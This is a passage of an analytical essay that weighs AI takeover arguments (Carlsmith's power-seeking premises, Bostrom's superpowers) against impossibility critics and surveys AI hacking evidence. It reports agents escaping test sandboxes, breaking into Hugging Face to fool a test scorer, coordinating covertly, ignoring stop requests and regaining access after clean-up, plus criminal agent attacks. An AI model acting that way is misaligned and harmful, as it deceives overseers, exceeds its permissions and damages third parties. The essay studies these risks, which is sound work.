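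The virus shows that something with very few abilities can destroy something with many. It is less clear how far this applies to AI. Viruses evolved their machinery for entering cells over a very long time. A machine that spread across the Earth would need energy, factories and raw materials, and the people opposing it could study it and change their tactics. Critch and Krueger offer the comparison only to show that such a scenario is possible in principle.

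A prepotent AI would not necessarily disempower people, who might keep some power over their future if they could channel its effects well enough after deployment. Critch and Krueger reserve the term "misaligned prepotent AI" for a system whose deployment would create conditions that the human species cannot survive. They believe an arbitrarily chosen prepotent system would most likely be misaligned in this sense, because people need specific temperatures, air, water and food, while machines can operate under the sea or on Mars.

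### Thresholds in company policy and law

AI developers and legislators now use related concepts to decide which models need special precautions. Their thresholds mostly concern a model's capability to help cause harm, not harm that has already occurred.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, has a High and a Critical level in cybersecurity. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating entire attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI explained in August 2026 that a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from beginning to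 end, "given only a high level desired goal".

Neither level's definition mentions human-likeness, understanding, consciousness or breadth. The Critical threshold refers to people only as supervisors the model doesn't need.

OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High. On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it designated GPT-6 Astra as its first Critical model. Two days later it released Astra with what its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly stronger protections against harmful cyber actions. A specialised successor, GPT-6 Cyber, followed on 5 November. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* (2026) reports that this model is also rated Critical, up from High for GPT-5.6 Cyber, and that OpenAI offers it only to vetted customers.

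On the day of Astra's release, OpenAI made a much grander claim, which Axios reported under the headline *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The Critical rating depends only on whether Astra can find and exploit flaws in well-protected systems, not on this claim. Someone who regards talk of an AGI era as marketing, or agrees with Landgrebe and Smith that there will never be one, can still accept that Astra has this ability.

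Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make and use known kinds of weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) records an updated threshold for novel weapons and another for the automation of AI research and development. The thresholds are defined by comparing what people could do with the model to what they could do without it, and again they don't refer to the kind of mind a model has.

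Anthropic judges that its newest model, released in November 2026, is below CB-2. Zvi Mowshowitz agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's safety documentation, but complains that nobody has said what test result would have led to a different decision. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, gave expert teams less help in a comparable exercise, so it is presumably below CB-2 as well.

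Mowshowitz disputes Anthropic's decision that the new model had not crossed the threshold for automated AI research. He cites an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9 and possibly as much as 3. The estimate is for a different internal model, which Mowshowitz considers reasonably close in capability, so it doesn't settle the dispute. The answer depends on how large the acceleration is and how much of it is due to the AI, which the definition of PASTA also leaves unclear.

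The November model also illustrates that danger depends only loosely on the machine itself. Its two versions, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, share one underlying model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable, the widely available version, blocks most biology research tasks and high-risk cybersecurity tasks, such as writing exploits. Organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. Any mind here would be the same in both versions, but a stranger could do far more damage with Mythos than with Fable.

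The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines "systemic risk", in outline, as a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose AI models, can spread at scale, and has a significant impact on the EU's market because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Regulators presume that a model has the relevant capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, so a new frontier model can fall under the rules before anyone has shown that it is dangerous.

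The Act does require some breadth, since it defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks. This is a much weaker sense of generality than the impossibility critics have in mind, and large language models can meet it even though Landgrebe and Smith call them narrow. But a specialised program for designing pathogens might not meet it, however harmful it was. Of the thresholds considered here, only the EU's could exclude a system for being too narrow.

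These thresholds can change. OpenAI began rewriting its framework after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, August 2026). Future ratings may therefore not mean the same as present ones.

### The result, not the cause

An obvious objection to defining danger by effects is that it doesn't explain why AI would ever take power from humanity. Saying that prepotent AI would do so is no answer, because "prepotent" just means that nobody could stop it. Similarly, the term "fatal infection" is clear but doesn't help a doctor tell which infections are fatal.

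Carlsmith raises this objection in a footnote about transformative AI. He accepts that AI that disempowered everybody would be transformative, but he doesn't use the concept to pick out the systems he wants to study, because that sort of transformation is what he is trying to forecast, and "it's the result, not the cause".

Given this objection, Landgrebe and Smith can easily answer everyone in this section. They can accept all the definitions and add that nothing will ever satisfy the more alarming ones. Karnofsky and his successors then have to give some reason beyond the definitions to expect such machines.

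Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone partly anticipate the problem. They define their levels by the potential for change, because nobody can be certain in advance whether a type of AI will cause the change. They can therefore classify a technology before its effects arrive. But judging potential relies on some view of how the technology would produce the effect, so their definition still lacks the account of causes it needs.

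Company thresholds have the advantage that testers can check them before anything goes wrong, as OpenAI did when it found that Astra was Critical. But their link to disaster is uncertain. A Critical model may do little damage if defenders use equally good models to find and repair flaws first, while a weaker model could do a great deal of damage to a hospital that hasn't updated its software in years. Carlsmith says he has yet to hear of a good capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for the risk he has in mind, and he doubts that one exists. The absence of a catastrophe so far since Astra's release doesn't show that OpenAI set its threshold too low, because the company added safeguards in response to the rating.

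The best answer to the objection is that these definitions were meant for setting priorities, not for making predictions. Karnofsky needed to know whether AI belonged among the problems his organisation should work on, so it was reasonable to ask first how much was at stake. Similarly, a hospital nurse can decide which emergency patients should be seen first by how badly off they are, before anyone has made the diagnosis needed to treat them.

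Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) takes this use of the concept further, arguing that AI will probably transform the world in several ways before AGI arrives, and that what people should do now depends on which way comes first. If AI has only modest effects until AI research suddenly starts to accelerate itself, preparing to automate safety research looks especially important. If AI first speeds up the whole economy, governments may be struggling to keep up and different groups may hold power by the time anyone can build AGI, so it would be more useful to work early on keeping a healthy balance of power. If AI first changes how people find information and make decisions, the reliability of the AI tools they use deserves attention now. Comparing these cases doesn't require deciding whether any of the machines would be human-like.

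However, Forethought has to consider causes to judge which transformation is likely to come first. The factors it lists include the technical capabilities each transformation requires, who is investing in them, and how long people would take to adopt the result.

Definitions by effects also help in the dispute with the impossibility critics, because they settle what would prove someone wrong. If a machine made changes to the Earth that all of humanity together could not stop, Landgrebe and Smith's claim that machines will never rule the world would be false, even if they still denied that the machine was intelligent.

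Defining the danger by effects doesn't explain why such a machine might come about. Carlsmith concedes that one can talk about AI systems that cause catastrophes without mentioning agency or objectives. He adds, "The question, though, is why one might expect that sort of behavior." His explanation relies on what he calls APS systems, which make plans and understand what power would do for them. These need not be AGI, but we normally attribute planning and understanding to minds. Critch and Krueger's example of runaway replication requires much less planning and understanding, but it also gives less reason to think that anyone would build such a machine or fail to stop it in time.

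## What is an advanced planning system, and how human must it be?

The letters in Carlsmith's term "APS system" stand for advanced, planning and strategically aware. He developed the idea in 2021 for Open Philanthropy to explain why an AI might take power from people. Part of it comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's list of dangerous skills.

### Bostrom's six superpowers

In chapter 6 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asks whether an AI that wanted to control the world could do so. He doesn't think a test score would help anyone to tell. If somebody established that an AI had an IQ of 6,455, we still wouldn't know what it could do, and it might be no more than a bundle of programs for solving IQ puzzles. So he names six tasks that matter strategically, and calls outstanding skill at any of them a superpower. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter,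 lists what each would give an AI:

1. *Intelligence amplification.* The AI could make itself more intelligent.
2. *Strategizing.* It could reach distant goals and overcome opposition.
3. *Social manipulation.* It could win human support, influence what people do, and talk its way out of confinement.
4. *Hacking.* It could steal computers, money and infrastructure, or break out of confinement.
5. *Technology research.* It could create military force, surveillance or transport into space.
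6. *Economic productivity.* It could earn money to spend on taking over the world.

An AI has one of these superpowers only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI that hacked better than any government would not qualify if the world's hackers together were better.

The list fits the capability reply because it covers competences without specifying what kind of mind has them. Bostrom also expects AIs to have skill profiles very different from ours, and thinks an AI could use one skill to gain others. For example, an AI that was very good at AI research might build itself the social skills it lacked.

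He is less sure that the skills come separately, a doubt that an impossibility critic could share. Building a machine with any one superpower seems to him "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building one with human-level general intelligence. He can imagine an exception, an engineering AI that designs new molecules superbly and can do nothing else. But he doubts this example, since such a machine might need much broader abilities to understand what its users want, obtain materials and deal with unforeseen faults.

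Bostrom borrows a takeover scenario from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which the AI needs superhuman skill only at designing molecules. It also has to find a gullible person online and get them to follow simple instructions. Bostrom says this takes no more than human intelligence, but Landgrebe and Smith would consider it the hard part.

Bostrom says that a patient, prudent agent strong in only a few narrow areas could take over much of the accessible universe, but he assumes that the agent has no opponents, and humanity would be one.

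The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom the guide quotes, doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a large gain in power. Bostrom points out that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity made humans spectacularly powerful. Davis replies that a much larger increase came before humans appeared and had no such effect. In his view, a supercomputer might compare to us as an elephant does to a mouse, with more intelligence but without the kind of power that humans gained.

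### Carlsmith's three properties

Carlsmith uses a similar list but sets a lower threshold. A system has *advanced capabilities* if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that, when done at an advanced level, give significant power in today's world. His examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. The system doesn't have to outperform the rest of civilisation combined, or beat the best humans at every task on the list.

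He says that this condition does not require human-level AI, superintelligence or AGI, and he finds some of these terms muddled. "Human-level AI" might mean a system that can do anything a human can do, but it is unclear whether that means an average human, the best human or any human at all. He says some people use "AGI" to mean little more than "*real* AI; the special sauce". He also thinks the usual contrast between AGI and narrow AI confuses the ability to learn tasks with the ability to perform them, and his own condition concerns performance.

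The system may consist of many smaller systems, as long as together they automate the tasks almost completely. No single part then needs a wide range of abilities.

The second property is *agentic planning*. A system has it if it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world to predict which actions lead to which outcomes. It chooses actions whose outcomes score well by its own criteria. AlphaGo does this, and as far as Carlsmith knows, so do various self-driving cars. Thermostats and forest fires don't. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request isn't planning in this sense either, unless it wrote the text to further an objective of its own.

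He was unsure whether some systems qualify, including AlphaStar, which plays the computer game StarCraft with complex, flexible strategies but may not represent their long-term consequences. He was also unsure about GPT-3, the best-known language model of the time. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face are much stronger candidates for advanced planning systems.

The definition does not require much of what people associate with a scheming machine. A planner need not have simple or constant objectives, plan in all circumstances, or be able to modify itself. A system that plans only after someone gives it a task, or that only answers questions, can still qualify.

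The third property, *strategic awareness*, requires the planner's models to represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping different forms of power over people and the real world. Carlsmith says that, loosely, such a system could answer questions about what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off, about as well as people can. It would also have to use those models when it planned. AlphaGo lacks strategic awareness because it models only the Go board.

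*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) describes situational awareness as a precondition for strategic awareness. Situational awareness is an AI's knowledge that it is an AI and of whether it is in training or in use. A program might have situational awareness without strategic awareness if, for example, it recognised that it was taking a test but did not know what money can buy.

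Planning and strategic awareness make power relevant to the machine's behaviour. A program told to cure a disease and a program told to make money on the stock market have different goals, but more computers would help both, and neither could finish its work if somebody switched it off. If they can plan and are aware of these facts, they have a reason to seek power whatever their final goals are. Writers on AI risk call this instrumental convergence. Carlsmith contrasts such systems with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't try to avoid being cleaned up.

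### Six premises and five per cent

The three properties are the first step of an argument that power-seeking AI could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. An existential catastrophe is, loosely, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability assuming all the earlier ones are true, so he can multiply the probabilities.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Product so far |
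|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once in use are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some systems in use do seek power in this way, and together cause, say, over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
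| 5. The problem grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to 5%. He would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking that doesn't fit the premises, such as by systems that fall short of being APS. The fifth figure is fairly low because he thinks people might well contain the problem after a trillion dollars of damage, which is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.

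These numbers are subjective estimates. His lowest and highest plausible figures gave answers of about 1% and about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, partly with his mood. He also worried that a long chain of premises might make the answer too low, because people hesitate to assign very high probabilities to any one step. As a check, he restated the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. But he was already used to thinking in the original six steps, so he didn't think the check proved much.

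In May 2022 he raised the overall estimate to more than 10%, but the revised paper still shows the 2021 figures for the separate premises. Changing either of the 40% figures to 80% would be enough to double the total.

### Which premise must an impossibility critic attack?

Only the first premise concerns what anyone can build. If APS systems are impossible, its probability is zero, and so is the product of all six. A proof that AGI is impossible might make APS systems less likely, but it wouldn't by itself rule them out, because they need not be AGI. The other five probabilities multiply to about 7.9%, so lowering only the first to 10% would reduce Carlsmith's total to about 0.8%. He calls any figure below 10% for that premise "weirdly confident", but he wrote that a year before Landgrebe and Smith's book appeared.

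Many philosophers who dispute this kind of argument challenge other premises. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review the "Problem of Power-Seeking" as one of two influential arguments for catastrophic risk, and state it as a claim about what advanced systems are likely to do under certain assumptions. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, argues that the leading mathematical theorems meant to support this claim face five challenges. If he is right, premises 3 and 4 lose some support, but not all of it, because Carlsmith tries to avoid relying on formal models in which an agent maximises a utility function. This dispute is about how advanced systems would behave, whereas an impossibility critic wants to show that there will never be any.

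To refute premise 1, a critic has to show that no machine could have all three properties together. Arguing that machines can't plan is a poor way to start, because AlphaGo already plans by Carlsmith's definition.

Strategic awareness is a better target for the critic. It requires a model of what would happen if the machine gained power over people, and Landgrebe and Smith hold that nobody can adequately model a society. But Carlsmith requires only a reasonably accurate model, about as good as people's, and people have no adequate model of society in Landgrebe and Smith's sense either. Generals sometimes expect quick victories and get long wars, and prime ministers sometimes call early elections and lose them. The critic therefore has to show that machines can't model society even as well as people do.

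Landgrebe and Smith do claim something close to this, since they rule out even rough models. But people have already written a great deal about how power works, and Carlsmith points out that training a system on large amounts of internet text is a poor way to keep it ignorant of its strategic situation. Landgrebe and Smith can answer, as they do about language models in general, that such a system would fail once events went beyond its training material. That would be a prediction about performance, which testers could check.

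The parts of an APS system may all be narrow, which is a further problem for the view that power requires one mind with many abilities. Carlsmith imagines a company that wants to automate its chief executive's long-term planning. One program predicts how a plan would affect earnings. Another generates plans that the first will rate highly, a third predicts whether a panel of human judges would find a plan legal and ethical, and a fourth divides the plan into tasks for further programs. Together they form a system that aims to raise the company's earnings, though no single program has that aim.

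This example shows that strategic planning doesn't have to take place in a single mind, but it is less effective against the argument from complex systems. The first program has to predict a market and the third has to predict human opinion, and Landgrebe and Smith say nobody can model such things. Dividing the work among several programs doesn't make any of them better at prediction.

Critics can also dispute premise 2 without proving anything impossible. The tasks that bring power may not need planners at all, and companies may do them with specialised programs that have no idea of the larger situation. Carlsmith gives this some weight. He says that claims of the form "humans do X by using Y, so an AI that does X will need Y" have a poor track record. For instance, people might once have expected a self-driving car to need a broad understanding of its surroundings, but those of 2021 had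 little. This record counts against critics who say that machines must understand the world before they can act effectively in it, and also against Carlsmith's own expectation that machines will need to plan. He says he would find it a substantial comfort to be wrong about that.

### How much of the human is left?

Carlsmith's model examples of planning are human, such as someone who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then takes it, or who works out the safest way to cut down a tree and then does so. But he doesn't require a machine to go through the same mental steps. It only has to do something close enough to planning that people can predict its behaviour by treating it as a planner.

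Carlsmith applies the same standard to people. Philosophers and scientists dispute whether human brains really consult a model of the world and choose the best-scoring action, but you can still predict that a friend with a 7 a.m. flight will set an alarm. Carlsmith thinks his argument requires only this sort of prediction, so proof that no machine can work the way a brain does would not refute it.

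One weakness of the standard is that we learn whether a machine behaves like a planner by watching it in ordinary situations, then use this to predict what it would do with a chance to take power, where nobody has watched it. A system might behave much like a planner when it books flights and not at all like one when the stakes are high. Carlsmith lists confusion about concepts such as planning and objectives among the most likely ways for his argument to mislead. He still uses these concepts because he thinks the case for expecting power-seeking is strongest when it assumes something like planning.

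The definition does not involve consciousness or feeling. He notes that an AI with planning and strategic awareness might also have whatever would make it deserve moral concern, but the argument does not depend on this.

An APS system must beat the best people at some tasks and understand the uses of power about as well as people do. It could meet both conditions and still be hopeless at looking after a child or answering a heckler, two of Landgrebe and Smith's tests. But understanding the uses of power requires knowledge of money, computers, laws, institutions and how people react to threats. So an APS system can be much less versatile than a person, but it must be far more versatile than AlphaGo.

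### What Carlsmith's admissions cost

The definition of an APS system isn't enough to support the capability reply. APS systems need not be AGI, but it doesn't follow that a machine could take power without being AGI. As Carlsmith explains, he deliberately defined APS systems broadly to avoid leaving out dangerous ones, and the definition includes some that might not be very threatening even when many of them act together.

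It may be that some APS systems lack general intelligence but every APS system capable of taking power has it. Plenty of people who can run ten kilometres have never had a coach, but it doesn't follow that someone could win a marathon without one. The reply needs an example of a system that could take power without general intelligence, and the definition of APS doesn't provide one.

A stricter definition would help if somebody could find the right one. But he doubts that any capability threshold is both necessary and sufficient for the danger, so the reply can't simply name a level of skill above which a machine could disempower humanity. This is partly because that level changes with the surrounding society and its technology, which affect how much power a skill brings.

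Carlsmith prefers a more precise threshold, at which unaided machines can do roughly any task better and more cheaply than human workers, but he says he doesn't think the threats require so much automation. If they did, that would be a problem for the capability reply, because the threshold resembles Karnofsky's automated work, which Landgrebe and Smith's argument counts against. Dividing the work among thousands of narrow programs wouldn't change that.

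Carlsmith makes his most damaging concession in a footnote about the wider worry behind his argument, that building agents much more intelligent than ourselves is "playing with fire". People often support this worry by saying that humans now control the fate of chimpanzees because humans are more intelligent. Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive but far from airtight. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but they never controlled the fate of mice. A single human without education or help might even fare worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Much of our power comes from groups, and from technology and culture that earlier generations built up.

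If this explains human dominance, a machine that beat the best scientists and hackers might still lack most of what made humans dominant. Carlsmith therefore allows that the wider worry may require "fuller automation of human cognitive abilities" than his condition of advanced capabilities implies. The explanation also somewhat weakens Simon's remark about asking the chimpanzees. Humans came to dominate chimpanzees with a very broad set of abilities and much accumulated culture, so their success is no evidence that a few of those abilities would have been enough.

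None of this establishes the critics' premise that only human-like general intelligence could disempower humanity. An AI would not have to repeat human history, because it could use the laboratories, networks and companies that people have already built, and hire or deceive the people who work in them. Carlsmith says only that the wider picture may need fuller automation, and he still holds that the danger doesn't require AGI. But that is his judgement about how much certain skills would achieve in the world, and it doesn't follow from the meaning of "APS system". The capability reply therefore needs evidence about how good machines can become at those skills and how well people could resist those machines.

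## How far can AI systems now hack?

The critics' argument from complex systems is weakest when applied to hacking, because networks consist largely of computers, which Landgrebe and Smith class as predictable logic systems. A program attacking a network can try something, observe the result and try again, much as AlphaGo could practise against itself.

The people who run a network are harder to predict. An administrator may notice something odd, change the passwords or unplug a machine. If the critics are right about complex systems, we would expect AI systems to do well against unattended networks and to have much more trouble when someone is actively defending the network.

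Hacking matters to the capability reply because an AI system that breaks into networks can gain money, information and computing power. An intruder in a payment system may be able to steal money, and one with the keys to a company's cloud account can run programs at that company's expense. In December 2026 the AI company Perplexity blocked an autonomous agent that tried to steal such keys, but related attacks obtained them at two other companies, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026).

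In November intruders got into a system that US intelligence agencies use to analyse news and other public material. Press reports suggest that they used ARTEX, an AI-driven attack program. Although the information was unclassified, a security specialist quoted in Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) pointed out that the analysts' searches alone would reveal American priorities and blind spots.

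### Tests on simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, tests them on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practice attacks. One range, "The Last Ones", represents a company's network. A full attack on it has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and would take people an estimated 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

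The range was an easy target because it had no active defenders, it lacked defensive tools that companies often have, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks that it already had access to.

A month later, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish AISI's other range, which involves industrial equipment, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

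AISI also measures progress by how long a human expert would need to do the tasks that models can do. For each model, it estimates the task length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months for the best models, and in February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Those rates multiply the length by about 2.8 and 5.9 per year, respectively. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

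These tasks can no longer measure the best models well. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview succeeded at all six every time, so the results don't show at what length it would start to fail. AISI also timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks but relied on estimates for the rest. However, it limited how much text the models could process for each task, which kept their scores down.

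AISI spent five months building a much harder range, called Zero Energy, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that two OpenAI models had solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-6 Astra, the first model OpenAI rated Critical for hacking, succeeded in 11 runs, and an unrelated fault cut short its twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

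Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, and the models had to gain administrative control of its research systems. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no planted route for an attacker to find. The models found routes anyway, by forming hypotheses, designing experiments to test them and building some of their own tools. This is a problem for Landgrebe and Smith's view that language models can respond only within their training material. They could reply that the models merely combined techniques that were all in that material. But good human hackers also combine known techniques, and if staying within the material still allows this, the limit gives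 a company little protection.

The test shows less about networks that people actively defend. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but no human or AI team watched for intruders or responded to them. The network was also small and had no real users or cloud services. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards against hacking, and a set-up error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended.

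Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, the British agency that helped review the range's security, warned against reading too much into the result. He said it doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or show that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. But he also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones.

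Booz Allen, a consulting firm that sells cybersecurity services, tested AI models on a network with defences. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, only Claude Mythos got from first access to full control. The firm scored the models on actions confirmed in the network's logs, not on the models' own reports. But it gave them no supporting software, which a real attacker would probably add.

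The public versions of the Astra models have the safeguards that AISI disabled, which provides some protection. The safeguards will help less once attackers can get a comparable model without them. In July 2026 AISI found that an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and modify) was 4 to 7 months behind the best models at hacking. Open-weight models from 2025 had been 6 to 10 months behind. If the gap stays at 4 to 7 months, a model as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra could be available to download in the first half of 2027.

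### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best-documented break-in by AI systems happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, could hack. The agents were supposed to stay inside isolated environments, but they got onto the internet and, without being told to, broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website lets developers share AI models and data.

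The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent software with a known flaw. The agent has to use the flaw to retrieve hidden data, called a flag, as proof of success. OpenAI reports in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. Some tasks were impossible because the flaw couldn't be used in the required way. Agents stuck on such tasks started leaving messages for one another on an internal OpenAI system, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart.

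Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, examined what happened next in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack. The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained complete control of one of them and obtained what OpenAI calls limited private data.

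Wijk and colleagues, who had access to the agents' written reasoning, found that the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. But some of them had read the research paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. Early reports, such as Fortune (2026), said instead that the agents were looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets.

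OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make this check, so the agents could have submitted their flags and passed. OpenAI gives the search for solutions more weight than the investigators do, calling it "a primary driver" of the incident, but it agrees that worry about the scorer kept the agents going. On either account, the agents were trying to pass a test, and that modest goal was enough to lead them into another company's servers, whether or not they wanted anything in a deeper sense.

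The agents also organised themselves to some extent. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the message board while it was active. Others risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the group. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have, even with a lot of time. But agents also got in each other's way and ignored requests to stop, and some refused to take part because they judged the attack unethical. By 13 July the group still had no general way to fool the scorer.

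OpenAI chose the dates that the investigators could cover, agreed on the list of questions with them, and could remove non-public information from their report. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the enormous records, though they say these agents are often unreliable. Their overall account matches OpenAI's, but the exact counts may be somewhat inaccurate.

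Other organisations have had similar problems. Anthropic has reported agents escaping from their test environments to cheat on tasks, and METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, according to the technology site The Decoder. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that agents with internet access went beyond their task during an AISI hacking test and took "sustained action against real people". AISI paused its riskiest tests and had resumed most of its work by October.

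### Deliberate attacks

Criminals now use AI agents to hack, and some of these attacks succeed. In October 2026, Reuters and a cybersecurity company described a campaign in which one operator's agents broke into websites linked to more than 100 companies, including the tractor maker Deere (summarised in Arab48's *مشغّل واحد استخدم وكلاء ذكاء اصطناعي في اختراق سيبراني*, 2026). The cybersecurity company estimated that about 10% of tasks succeeded across a wider set of over 1,100 attack projects. That rate is low, but a low rate matters less to an attacker whose agents can try many targets at once.

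Some of the break-ins were also less serious than the number of companies suggests. Deere found no sign that the intruders had reached sensitive information, and the appliance maker SharkNinja said they had reached only a separate product support website. Reuters couldn't establish how much data the intruders had stolen.

In November Google reported what was probably the first fully automated cyberattack. Russian-speaking hackers had set up agents that, without human help, found software flaws and worked out how to exploit them, according to Інше ТВ's *У Google заявили про першу в історії повністю автоматизовану кібератаку* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Politico report. The targets were French media, entertainment and education websites. The earlier Hugging Face attack was also autonomous, but it was not a planned crime.

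In the same month, Switzerland confirmed its first five cyberattacks involving AI agents. Four succeeded, two of them against critical infrastructure, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). These organisations presumably had people responsible for security, so the absence of defenders in AISI's tests can't fully explain why AI systems get in. But people can also break into defended organisations, and a list of successful attacks doesn't show how an AI system would fare against a security team that knew it was there.

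### Holding on to a network

To disempower people through computer networks, an AI system would have to keep its access when the owners tried to cut it off. Hugging Face cut off OpenAI's agents on 13 July, about two days after the main attack began. A large share of the agents' runs had already ended simultaneously on 12 July, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not determine. The agents could act only during runs that OpenAI had started.

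OpenAI had more trouble with its own systems. Its agents first reached the internet without permission in late May. On 5 July, after heavy agent activity caused an outage, OpenAI's security team began a clean-up that blocked a known route to greater access and wiped the agents' message board. By 8 July the agents had a new board and a new way onto the internet, and they later gained full administrator control of a group of OpenAI's research computers. OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July.

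OpenAI's failure to recognise the problem mattered more here than the agents' ability to resist it. One OpenAI team had seen an agent using the message board in May, but the leaders of the July clean-up didn't know that the board existed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports that the company missed several warnings. OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring the agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the agents could have prevented the shutdown once the company decided on it.

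In a longer attack, an agent spent more than two weeks targeting a European telecommunications company and 13 organisations that used its data centre, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom*. When security software blocked one of its methods, the agent switched to another without asking its operator. It therefore coped with automatic defences, but these don't study an intruder and change tactics as a person might. Much of the account comes from the agent's own reports. Malbear Labs, the security group that found them, doesn't say whether it checked them with the victims.

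Malbear found the campaign because the attacker had left the agent's files unprotected on the internet. Researchers similarly discovered the October campaign through exposed control panels. More careful attackers are less likely to be discovered, so we can't determine from the known cases the longest time an AI system has kept access to a network.

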